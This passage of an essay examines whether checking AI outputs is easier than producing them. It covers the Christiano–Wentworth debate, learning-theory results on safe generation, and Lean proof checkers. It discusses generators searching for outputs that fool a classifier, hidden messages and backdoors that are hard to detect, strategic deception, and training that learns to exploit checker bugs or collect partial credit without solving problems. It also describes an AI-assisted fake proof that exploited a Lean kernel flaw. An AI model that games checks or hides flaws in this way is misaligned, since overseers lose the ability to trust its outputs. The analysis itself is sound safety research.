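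Wentworth answered that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence, since people would mostly miss them even if they were common. He suggested looking in contests for obscure C code. Christiano replied that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. Software also allows a decisive test, because anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can use it to attack the system. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once they were explained.

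Another participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. This is a particular problem for a safety classifier, because when it passes an output after finding nothing wrong, the reliability of that verdict depends on how thoroughly it searched.

### When the generator must supply evidence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, made a more technical objection. P and NP are classes of problems, and a problem can have many proof systems, or sets of rules for what counts as proof of a "yes" answer. She considers a fixed problem and any proof system for it that is sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of something false, and complete, meaning every true case has a proof.

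Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof in a given proof system whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. We can then define a second proof system in which every proof is blank and the checker runs A. Checking in the second system takes no more work than finding a proof in the first. So for a fixed problem, checking is never harder than finding if we are free to choose the proof system.

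Kosoy's argument assumes that someone else has chosen the case to settle, whereas Wentworth's generator picks its own program. If a person has to show that a program chosen by someone else halts, checking the answer is easier than producing it. The number of steps the program takes is a proof that it halts, because a checker can run it for that many steps and see whether it stops. But no method can find this number for every program that halts and also identify every program that never does.

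A generator can often make its output easy to check by attaching evidence. One participant in the thread gave the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but factoring the product takes a checker far more work. If the generator also provides the two primes, the checker can multiply them and test that each is prime.

This works less well when the claim is that something is absent. Another participant gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if it contains none, that isn't easy to verify by looking at the plan. Many safety claims have this form, such as that a program contains no backdoor. The injury classifier's task was easier because a sentence is short and a reader can usually see everything in it.

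### Recognising some safe outputs and refusing the rest

A safety classifier can pass only the outputs it recognises as safe and block all others, including many that are safe. The proof about H rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that passes only halting programs and blocks some of them by mistake.

One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a simple halting test that passes a program only if it contains no loops and never calls itself. A less strict checker could also allow loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, such as "do this 500 times" or "do this once for each name on the list". Every program that meets these conditions halts on every input, and the checker can confirm them by reading the code without running it.

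Sorting a list, multiplying two tables of numbers and testing whether a number is prime all fit this form. But programmers often write a loop that repeats until a search succeeds, and the checker blocks such loops even when the search always succeeds. The programmer can sometimes fix this by working out a limit on the number of repetitions. For example, Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers repeats until a remainder reaches zero. The remainder falls by at least one each time, so the smaller number is a safe limit.

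Cleverer rules can reduce this loss but not remove it. Suppose a checker always returns a verdict and passes only programs that halt on every input. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be a list of the programs it passes that turn one whole number into another, and let D(n) be Pₙ(n) + 1. A program can compute D(n) for every n by finding Pₙ, running it on n and adding 1. But D differs from each Pₙ at input n, so the checker blocks every program that computes D, although some of them always halt.

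Accepting only programs whose form guarantees that they halt loses little in practice. A developer can put any program inside a loop that runs it one step at a time and stops after 2⁶⁴ steps. At a billion steps a second, reaching that limit would take 585 years, so the program still does everything a user would have waited for. The main losses are some speed and programs that should run indefinitely, such as the software behind a website. A generator that rarely writes in the permitted form would also need more attempts for each program that passes.

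Other kinds of safety require giving up more useful outputs. A participant in the thread pointed to websites that don't let visitors post HTML, the code used for web pages, because it is hard to tell harmless HTML from harmful HTML. Many accept a simpler notation such as Markdown instead, which gives visitors less control over how their posts look. Using the same approach to keep injuries out of stories might mean allowing only descriptions of scenery, which would make a story generator nearly useless for battles.

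The bounded-loop rule partly resolves the argument about sending outputs back. Wentworth's adversary can't get an endless program past the rule, because every program the rule permits eventually stops. Christiano's policy is therefore safe when "obviously fine" means that the output satisfies a rule like this one, and proof checkers extend the idea to much richer properties. But if the phrase only means that a person or a learned classifier is confident, the adversary can search for cases where that confidence is wrong.

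### The counting argument

Wentworth had used a different argument earlier in 2022, in the discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposes building an AI that does alignment research. He considered all possible ten-page documents. An evaluator would judge some of them to be good alignment proposals, but only some of those would actually be good. Being good is an extra, complicated condition, and Wentworth argued that each such condition makes the set exponentially smaller, so far more proposals look good than are good.

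Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ look like promising proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A random choice among the promising-looking proposals would be correct with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Selecting harder for looking good wouldn't help, because the bad proposals in this group already look as good as the correct ones.

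Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors. It implies that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work will be persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He also objected that, if the argument were right, an evaluator's skill wouldn't matter until it was almost perfect. This seemed obviously wrong to him, and Wentworth agreed that the point was a crux of their disagreement.

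The filtering formula supports Christiano here, because it depends on p, the share of bad outputs among those the generator produces. A count of all possible documents determines p only if the generator picks among them at random, and no useful generator does. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are good and all of these pass, while another 2% are bad but persuasive enough to pass. Then 83% of the outputs that pass are good, no matter how many persuasive bad documents could exist.

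The counting argument becomes stronger when the generator is trying to look good. Wentworth pointed out that people who write proposals can observe their own thinking, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Another participant added that people seeking the truth explore only a tiny part of the set of persuasive ideas, and most of what they find is true. An AI that learns only from an evaluator's approval has no preference for the truth, so the number of persuasive mistakes available to it matters more.

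More time for evaluation helps, though perhaps not enough. One participant guessed that the number of persuasive ideas might fall from 2³⁰⁰ in a training run to 2²⁵⁰ if Christiano thought about each for a day, and to 2¹⁵⁰ if he had five years. If 2¹⁰⁰ proposals were correct, only one in 2⁵⁰ of the ideas that still persuaded him after five years would be right. Christiano expected fooling people to be easier than doing good work when evaluations are short. With long evaluations and well-informed critics, he thought doing good work would rapidly become easier than fooling people.

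### Leike's strong and weak claims

In the same discussion, Leike distinguished a strong version of his principle from a weaker one. The strong version is that human evaluators can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If this were true, he wrote, reward modelling based on their judgments should in principle be enough to align an AI that does alignment research. Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, but he wasn't certain it would be false for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research.

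The version that Leike qualified with "at least" is a much weaker requirement on the evaluator, because it allows any number of false rejects. He allowed them because a developer can make up for rejected good proposals with more computation. Suppose that 90% of a generator's proposals are bad. An evaluator who accepts no bad proposals but rejects 90% of the good ones passes 1% of all proposals. The system then needs 100 draws on average to get a proposal that passes, but every one that passes is good. With an evaluator who accepts every good proposal and 1% of the bad ones, the system needs only about nine draws, but 8% of what passes is bad, however many proposals it draws.

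Extra computation can't make up for every kind of false reject, however. If an evaluator rejects nine in ten good proposals roughly at random, drawing ten times as many will compensate. But if it rejects every good proposal that uses an unfamiliar idea, no number of draws will get one through. A reward model trained on those judgments would also train the generator to avoid unfamiliar ideas.

Leike's weak claim is that AI-assisted people are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic about this. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the bugs, but if another model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is one is much easier than finding it. Even if the weak claim is true, assisted evaluators may accept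 some bad proposals, so unlike the strong claim, it doesn't make reward modelling sufficient.

In the 2022 thread, Christiano argued that people in mathematics, computer science and physics recognise a robust formulation of a problem much more easily than they come up with one. Some participants doubted that evaluation is easy in a field as unsettled as alignment. Wentworth thought evaluation is easy in those other fields because researchers have already built the right foundations, which alignment still lacks.

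In a similar exchange about cryptography, Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good encryption system is easier than designing one. Another participant replied with a rough estimate that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about 10% as much effort as learning to judge it by discovering all the attacks a designer has to worry about. Even after that work, nobody had proved that AES was secure.

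Similarly, a safety classifier can judge a sentence in a fraction of a second, but Redwood first needed more than 160,000 examples to train one. Whether checking seems easier than producing depends on whether one counts the work of learning to check.

### Easy, or only easier

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), suggesting that most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI come from what he took to be Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. He thought this belief leads Christiano to expect that people can delegate alignment work to AI. Wentworth considered the belief badly wrong. He claimed that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix.

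One of Wentworth's examples is a desk whose screen sits at an awkward angle. The owner adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later and may not connect the two. Buyers don't choose desks by screen angle, so manufacturers have little reason to improve it. Wentworth expects AI systems' alignment work to have similar flaws, which the people who asked for it won't know to look for.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth had argued against a different claim. Shah and Christiano hold that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when both are hard. Shah said that refrigerator flaws buyers fail to notice would matter to this claim only if designing a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them. He added that their optimism about delegating work to AI didn't depend much on checking being easy. Other critics pointed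 out that a buyer who can't make a chair can at least confirm that it is comfortable.

For a safety classifier, Wentworth's question is usually the more relevant one. A filter needs a low miss rate, and the fact that generating safe outputs is even harder doesn't lower it. Suppose that writing a secure program takes a team ten years and confirming that it's secure takes five. Checking is then easier than producing, but a classifier that reads the program for a few seconds won't be reliable unless it has learned to do those five years of work. The comparison between checking and producing matters more to a developer who is deciding where to put effort.

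Wentworth listed problems that he thought nobody knows how to check. One is whether a refrigerator is the best choice for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't write down a test for that even with unlimited computing power. Another arises when he and 99 other people each make one part of a product and the product fails. He may not know whether his own part worked. A commenter replied that complexity theory is of little use in such cases. The theory concerns precisely defined tasks, and nobody has defined the refrigerator task.

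Others accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that most important ones are. He answered that one such property may be enough, because people can't safely leave the work of aligning an AI system to others if their survival depends on the system having a property they can't check for. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its concept of "human" extends to new situations as ours does. Another participant replied that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which people can check for, and that finding the simpler ones would help developers study the rest or stop training deceptive systems.

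The most direct test would have the same models solve a set of problems and judge proposed solutions to them, then compare error rates and computation. Recent progress in AI is less direct evidence. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to become much smarter at tasks whose results are easy to verify, because those tasks are much easier to solve, and to remain uneven elsewhere. This agrees with Leike's view that evaluation provides a training signal. But if Wei is right, AI's successes will come disproportionately from tasks with good checks, so they are poor evidence about tasks without them.

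In a 2026 essay, Leike writes that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise hard, "fuzzy" tasks, where quality is a matter of judgment, and made little progress. They didn't know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, which left their methods nothing to improve. If models never learn good research judgment, Leike suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting results many times.

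## What learning theory says about building a generator from a judge of validity

The dispute over checking outputs and producing them rests mostly on examples. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from data, has theorems, but only for a simpler setting where every output is clearly valid or invalid. In that setting, researchers have asked whether a good generator must already contain a good classifier, and how much work it takes to build a good generator given a perfect classifier.

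### The classifier inside a generator

Kalai and colleagues proved a link between the two kinds of error. They split a finite set of plausible strings into a set V of |V| valid strings and a set E of |E| errors. A base model, which is a language model that has had only its initial training on a large body of text, gives each string a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E. They assume the training text follows its own distribution and contains no errors.

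Their classification test is called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any generator can serve as a classifier for this test. It counts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, and as invalid otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong. Then, for every base model,

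err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the generator and the training distribution give to the strings above the threshold.

The two halves of the test have equal weight, so 2·err_iiv is the share of training text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The generator assigns every accepted error a probability above the threshold 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the generator produces one of them. The share of training text rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the generator produces a string that isn't above the threshold. Such a string is either an error or one of at most |V| valid strings, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds proves that 2·err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

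Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model gives all 365 dates the same probability of being someone's birthday. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Each date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the valid one, and err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. If the model instead gives the correct date for 80% of the birthdays it is asked for and picks uniformly at random for the rest, err_iiv is 10% and the bound is 19.7%.

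Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such facts a model can't learn. They use Alan Turing's method, in which the share of examples that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts a correction for sampling from this bound, about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for 100 million.

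A model can also fail because it is too simple. A trigram model picks each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next word in both, even though "her mind" should follow the first and "his mind" the second. On these prompts, it does no better than chance as a classifier and is wrong at least half the time as a generator. More data wouldn't help, but a separate classifier that reads the whole sentence would.

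### Necessary but not sufficient

Rearranging the bound gives err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2. If a model that generates birthdays makes errors 1% of the time and has a δ of 0.5%, the classifier derived from it is wrong at most 0.9% of the time. So a generator with few errors and a small δ can also be used to tell valid strings from random errors.

Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration and explain why it is usually small after initial training. Suppose training could scale the probabilities of all above-threshold strings up or down together. The slope of the training loss with respect to that scaling has absolute value δ. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training that has settled at a minimum should leave δ close to zero.

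This condition explains why Wentworth's example of programs that halt is consistent with the theorem. A generator that always writes a program to print "hello" never makes an error, although it can't tell which other programs halt. But it gives all its probability to a tiny part of what programmers write, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer constrains its error rate. Producing valid outputs can therefore be easier than checking validity if the generator may keep to a narrow set of outputs, but a generator that has to match the full distribution of valid outputs needs the ability to check.

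A model that may abstain escapes the bound in the same way. Suppose "I don't know" counts as valid, makes up 5% of the training text, and is the model's only answer. The model gives probability 1 to a string that has probability 0.05 in the training text, so δ is 0.95. The classifier wrongly rejects the other 95% of valid text, so 2·err_iiv is also 0.95 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only for base models. A system could avoid them by answering from a fixed database, using a calculator for sums and otherwise abstaining.

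The theorem doesn't show that being able to classify validity is enough to generate valid outputs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely valid strings and a million errors. A generator could give 90% of its probability to one error and split the other 10% evenly among the valid strings. Every valid string then has probability 0.0001, far above the threshold of one in a million, so the classifier inside the generator makes only one mistake, which is to accept that error. Its err_iiv is 0.00005% and δ is zero, yet the generator is wrong 90% of the time. The test picks errors uniformly, so the one the generator produces constantly barely affects err_iiv.

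### Learning from good examples and an oracle

Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, study how to build a generator from a judge of validity. Their learner receives random examples of valid text and can query a validity oracle, a judge that never errs, about any string. It also has a family Q of candidate generators, such as all models of a certain size, none of which needs to match the true distribution.

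A generator's validity is the probability that its output is valid, and its invalid rate is the remainder. Its coverage loss is the average, over new examples of real text, of a penalty that grows as the generator gives an example less probability. One such penalty is the logarithm of 1 over that probability, capped at some maximum M. Without a cap, giving zero probability to a single real example would make the loss infinite, so the learner could never exclude any of the training text.

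Hanneke and colleagues imagine training text that mixes poems by four-year-olds with articles from a leading mathematics journal. A model may learn to imitate the style of the articles without learning to write correct proofs. It can't tell from the examples alone that its proofs are wrong, but it could find out by querying an oracle that judges validity, and then write only children's poems. The learner's goal is a generator whose loss is within ε₁ of the best fully valid generator in the class Q and whose invalid rate is at most ε₂.

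A proper learner must return a member of Q, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a member of Q with a filter around it. Hanneke and colleagues show how much this difference matters with a family of generators, each with its own number i. Generator i outputs 0 half of the time and i the other half. The real data consist entirely of zeros, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one secret number. A proper learner has to find the secret number, but the examples give no clue to it, so if the number is 100 bits long, the search could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ questions, or about 10³⁰. An improper learner can return a generator that always outputs 0, which is always valid and covers the data perfectly.

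Their Theorem 2 proves that this also happens in a less contrived family, uniform distributions over boxes in d dimensions. Any proper learner that achieves nearly the best loss and an invalid rate of even 25% needs exponentially many queries in d. The exponent in the proof is small, about d/216, so the bound is weak for 200 dimensions, but for 10,000 it is on the order of 10²⁰ queries.

A developer who wants one finished model of a fixed design is roughly in the position of a proper learner. The result shows that even a perfect judge and unlimited computing time can't guarantee success with a manageable number of questions. Training such a model could still succeed in practice, because real data may be more informative than these examples.

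### An algorithm that learns from its own mistakes

For the improper learner, Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that works with a moderate number of queries:

1. Draw a set of valid examples and start an empty list of known invalid strings.
2. Find the generator in Q that fits the examples best while giving zero probability to everything on the list.
3. Draw a batch of outputs from this generator and ask the oracle about each one. If all are valid, return the generator.
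4. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 2.
5. If this hasn't finished after R rounds, pick one of the R generators at random and filter it. The filter lets an output through only if at least one generator from a later round could also have produced it, and replaces anything else with a fixed valid string.

The filter in the last step works because each round's batch is large. If a candidate in Q shared more than a tiny fraction of a round's invalid outputs, the batch would almost certainly contain one of the shared strings, and the list would exclude that candidate from later rounds. So each later generator can let through at most ε₂/R of invalid output, and together they let through less than ε₂.

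The filter also loses little coverage. It blocks a real example only if the chosen generator was the last one able to produce it, and each example has at most one last generator. If the generator is chosen at random from R rounds, the filter therefore loses on average at most 1/R of the examples that matter.

In this setting, a classifier is enough to produce a generator that stays safe without consulting the classifier once it is built, because the later generators filter its outputs. However, the developer has to keep up to R generators, where R is proportional to M/ε₁.

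Theorem 3 gives the cost. With probability at least 3/4, which repetition can raise, the algorithm succeeds using a number of examples proportional to (M²/ε₁²)·ln|Q| and a number of oracle queries proportional to (M²/(ε₁²·ε₂))·ln|Q|, where |Q| is the number of candidate generators. Suppose M is 10, ε₁ is 0.5 and Q has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, as many as 1,000 yes-or-no settings allow. Then M²/ε₁² is 400 and ln|Q| is 693. Leaving out constant factors, the learner needs about 277,000 examples, however strict the limit on invalid outputs. The queries depend on that limit:

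| Tolerated invalid rate (ε₂) | Oracle queries, without constant factors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 28 million |
| 0.1% | 277 million |
| 1 in a million | 277 billion |

The number of queries grows as 1/ε₂, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many queries. If every round were needed, the constants in the proof would multiply the figures by about 1,000. For a generator the size of Redwood's, with 2.7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, ln|Q| is about 30 billion, and a 1% limit would take 10¹⁵ queries even without the constants. Bounds of this kind usually far overstate what neural networks need, so how the number of queries grows is more informative than the totals.

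The number of outputs needed to test a finished generator also grows as 1/ε₂. To be 95% confident that the invalid rate is below ε₂, a tester needs about 3/ε₂ outputs in a row with no failure. That is about 100,000 outputs for the 0.003% rate that Redwood's filter reached, and about three trillion for a rate of one failure in a trillion.

If no candidate in Q is fully valid, or the valid ones cover too little, a developer may choose to accept some share α of invalid outputs. Hanneke and colleagues gave an algorithm that comes within ε₂ of that share, but the number of queries it needs grows roughly as 1/ε₂³. They knew of no efficient way to run it and left finding one as an open problem.

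Even the main algorithm is hard to apply to a language model. Its second step needs a generator that gives exactly zero probability to certain strings, but a neural language model normally gives every string a nonzero probability. The final filter would then let everything through, because any later generator could have produced any output. A developer could treat very small probabilities as zero, but would have to choose the cutoff.

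The number of queries also depends on what the judge can be asked. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a process verifier, which decides whether an unfinished string can still be completed in a way that meets the constraints. With such a verifier for the secret 100-bit number, the learner could ask whether any valid number starts with 1 and then settle the remaining bits one by one, using about 100 questions instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰. But deciding whether an unfinished text has a valid completion may be much harder than judging a complete text.

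### Generation in the limit

Other theoretical work studies what a learner can do without any judge. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) define a game in which a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known, possibly infinite collection and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the learner outputs a string that has not yet been revealed. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language. They proved that a learner can always succeed, for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

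This was surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that a learner can't in general work out which language it is seeing. Suppose the language is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. A learner that hasn't yet seen 7 can't tell whether 7 is missing or will appear later, and there is always some number it hasn't seen. But it can easily generate valid numbers by always outputting one larger than any it has seen. It will eventually pass the missing number and make no more mistakes.

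*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language to the game. The adversary reveals strings from both the target language and the harmful one, and labels each with the language it came from. A string can belong to both. The learner has to output new strings that are in the target language but not in the harmful one. If only finitely many such strings exist, it must eventually output a special symbol meaning it has nothing safe to offer. The learner is never told whether its outputs were safe.

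Their main theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language from examples. An algorithm that solved safe generation for every pair of lists could identify the language in Gold's game, which no algorithm can do in general. Adding a safety requirement therefore removes the general guarantee that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved, even though the learner also sees examples of harm.

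An example with whole numbers shows how an adversary can win. In the main scenario, every number is in the target language and the even ones are harmful, so the odd numbers are safe. In the rival scenario for each n, the target language contains the numbers up to n and all even numbers, and the harmful language contains the even numbers up to n and all multiples of 4. The only safe outputs above n in that rival scenario are even numbers that aren't multiples of 4, such as 10 or 14.

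The adversary first reveals the numbers up to n, which fit both scenarios, and then continues as if the rival were true. The learner must eventually output a number like 14, or it fails in the rival scenario. The adversary then reveals the next odd number and fills in any gaps, which rules out that rival but fits another with a larger n. If it repeats this forever, it reveals exactly the main scenario, in which the learner has produced harmful even numbers infinitely often.

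Anastasopoulos and colleagues also describe a case in which a learner can always succeed, where infinitely many safe strings remain whichever target and harmful languages the adversary picks from the lists. The learner can then assume the smallest target language and the largest harmful one that fit the evidence. Without that guarantee, these cautious assumptions may leave nothing to output even when safe strings exist. The researchers conclude that, in practice, an overly broad definition of harm can itself make the task impossible, while narrow definitions leave it achievable.

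The learner in this game has labelled examples but no classifier. With an oracle for the safe strings, it could check 14 directly. It could also go through all strings in order and output the first new one that passes, and this search always ends if any safe string remains. The impossibility result therefore shows that labelled examples chosen by someone else can be a much weaker resource than an oracle the learner can query. It isn't evidence against using a classifier.

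### Learners that can ask questions

Later work lets the learner ask whether a string of its choice belongs to the target language. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that if a learner can generate from a collection of languages by asking finitely many questions, it can also do so without asking any. Infinitely many questions do help, and even let the learner identify the target language in any countable collection. *Language Generation with Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper, also considers a learner that finds out after each output whether it was a mistake, which is closer to training on a classifier's verdicts.

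*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies two requirements stronger than eventual success. A stable learner eventually settles on one infinite set of outputs and stops changing it, much as a developer finishes training a model and releases it. A certifiable learner can also tell from the evidence so far that everything in its set is valid. The paper proves that a learner that can succeed with questions can also do so stably, but that certification is still impossible for some collections.

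Suppose a language contains every positive integer except at most one, and a learner asks whether 1, 2, 3 and so on belong to it. If 1,000 is missing, the learner finds out at the thousandth question and knows that every other number is included. If nothing is missing, every answer is yes. The learner correctly settles on the set of all positive integers, but it can never rule out that a number it hasn't asked about is missing. Similarly, a developer who tests a model with a perfect classifier and finds no failures can't rule out failures among untested outputs. Keeping the classifier as a filter avoids this problem because it only has to judge the outputs the model actually produces.

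Success "in the limit" also allows any number of mistakes. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) give an algorithm that makes at most log₂N mistakes on a finite list of N languages, or 19 for a million languages. Each language starts with the same weight, and the algorithm outputs the new string whose languages have the greatest total weight. When the next real example arrives, the algorithm drops the languages that don't contain it and doubles the weight of those that contain it but not the algorithm's output. Every mistake doubles the weight of the true language. The dropped languages have at least as much weight as the doubled ones, because the algorithm chose the string with the greatest weight, so the total never grows. The true language's weight can't exceed that total, so it can double at most log₂N times.

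The guarantees are weaker for infinite lists. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) points out that success in the limit may give no control over a learner's mistakes during any fixed period. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the goal, letting the learner make mistakes forever as long as they stay below a set fraction of its outputs. That standard is reasonable for a harm as minor as a misspelling, but a developer worried about catastrophes would need the fraction to be extremely small.

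### What the theorems take for granted

Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee counts an output as invalid only if the oracle rejects it. If a real classifier consistently passes some kind of unsafe output, those strings never reach the list of known invalid ones, and the algorithm may keep producing them. Random mistakes would be easier to handle, because repeated verdicts could correct them. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a learned classifier usually repeats the same mistake on the same string. Learning from examples can be fragile too. Bai and colleagues constructed collections for which generation in the limit is possible from correct examples but impossible if the adversary may include a single wrong one.

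The theory also leaves out the kind of attackers a chatbot faces. Hanneke and colleagues' generators take no prompts, and Kalai and colleagues' version with prompts draws them from a fixed distribution. Their results therefore concern the average error rate, not the worst case, which is what matters under attack. Generation in the limit does include an adversary that can choose the order of the examples, but it has to label them truthfully and can't write a prompt designed to make the generator fail.

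Finally, the theorem assumes the learner can ask as many questions as it needs. With the same small family of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ generators and the same loss target as before, the 166,210 labels behind Redwood's classifier would give a bound of about 167% on the invalid rate under Theorem 3's formula, which guarantees nothing. A learned classifier can answer billions of queries at low cost, but it violates the assumption that the judge never errs. Human judges are slower and more expensive, and they also make mistakes. A compiler or proof checker can answer any number of questions and is exact about the rules it enforces.

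## Proofs and tests: where the checker is exact or nearly so

If a classifier never passes a bad output, its miss rate m is zero, and the filtering formula gives r = 0 for every prompt. On a prompt where 99.9% of outputs are bad, rejection sampling would take about 1,000 draws on average, but the output it returned would be good. An attacker who chose difficult prompts could at most slow the system down or keep it from answering. Training would be safer too, because the generator couldn't raise its score by producing bad outputs that the classifier misses. Programs that check mathematical proofs come closest to this ideal.

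### How a proof checker works

The best-known proof checker is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura invented at Microsoft more than a decade ago. An author states a theorem exactly and then gives a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or a theorem it has already accepted.

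One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, if a = 2k and b = 2j for some whole numbers k and j, then there is a whole number n with a + b = 2n. The proof has to supply n, which is k + j, and justify the equation 2k + 2j = 2(k + j) by citing the distributive law. The kernel checks that the equation is an instance of that law. If the proof gave n = k + j + 1 instead, no rule would justify the resulting equation and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel would also reject a proof that gave the correct n without justifying the equation.

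The kernel never has to decide whether an argument is convincing, and it doesn't matter how the author found the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model makes something up, the kernel rejects it and the model must try again. But the kernel also rejects sound arguments that leave gaps, as human proofs constantly do, so formal proofs are very long.

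### Bugs in the checker

Lean's logic rules out invalid proofs, but its kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain definitions. skybrian's discussion-site post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

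The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) say that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and the release notes warn that a single proof could exploit both.

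Faults outside the kernel can mislead users too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean marking an implausibly short proof of the theorem as checked. The trick relied on a faulty function for cutting up strings of text.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and checks that it proves the theorem in the file, but even this process did not stop the July bug.

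These faults matter more in training than in ordinary use. A generator that makes millions of attempts and earns a reward whenever one passes will learn to exploit any bug it finds as readily as it learns to prove theorems. But developers can fix a faulty kernel permanently and recheck all the old proofs, which nobody can do with a learned classifier's mistakes because they are spread over billions of parameters.

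### Training on a reward that a program can check

Training with an exact checker is reinforcement learning in which each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The generator makes several attempts at each problem, then the developer updates it and moves on to new problems. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes AI systems learning to write better Lean code by this kind of trial and error.

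In a common version of the method, the adjustment for each attempt is proportional to its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes get a push of +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. If none passes, the average is zero and so is every push, so the generator learns nothing from the problem, however much computation the attempts used. A problem that every attempt solves teaches nothing either. The chance that a group of eight is of any use depends on how often the generator already succeeds:

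| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that eight attempts include a pass and a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% |

In the last row, a developer would need about 125,000 groups of eight to get one that the generator can learn from. So even a perfect checker doesn't help with a problem far beyond the generator's ability.

Developers can start with easier problems and hope that the learning carries over to harder ones. They can also give partial credit, such as for the share of tests a program passes, but the generator may learn to collect that credit without ever solving the problem. Proofs allow a better solution, because the checker can judge each intermediate result on its own. Suppose a theorem depends on ten smaller results and the generator proves each of them half the time. It would prove all ten together in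 only one of every 1,024 attempts on average. If it submits them separately, it needs an average of two attempts for each result, or 20 in total.

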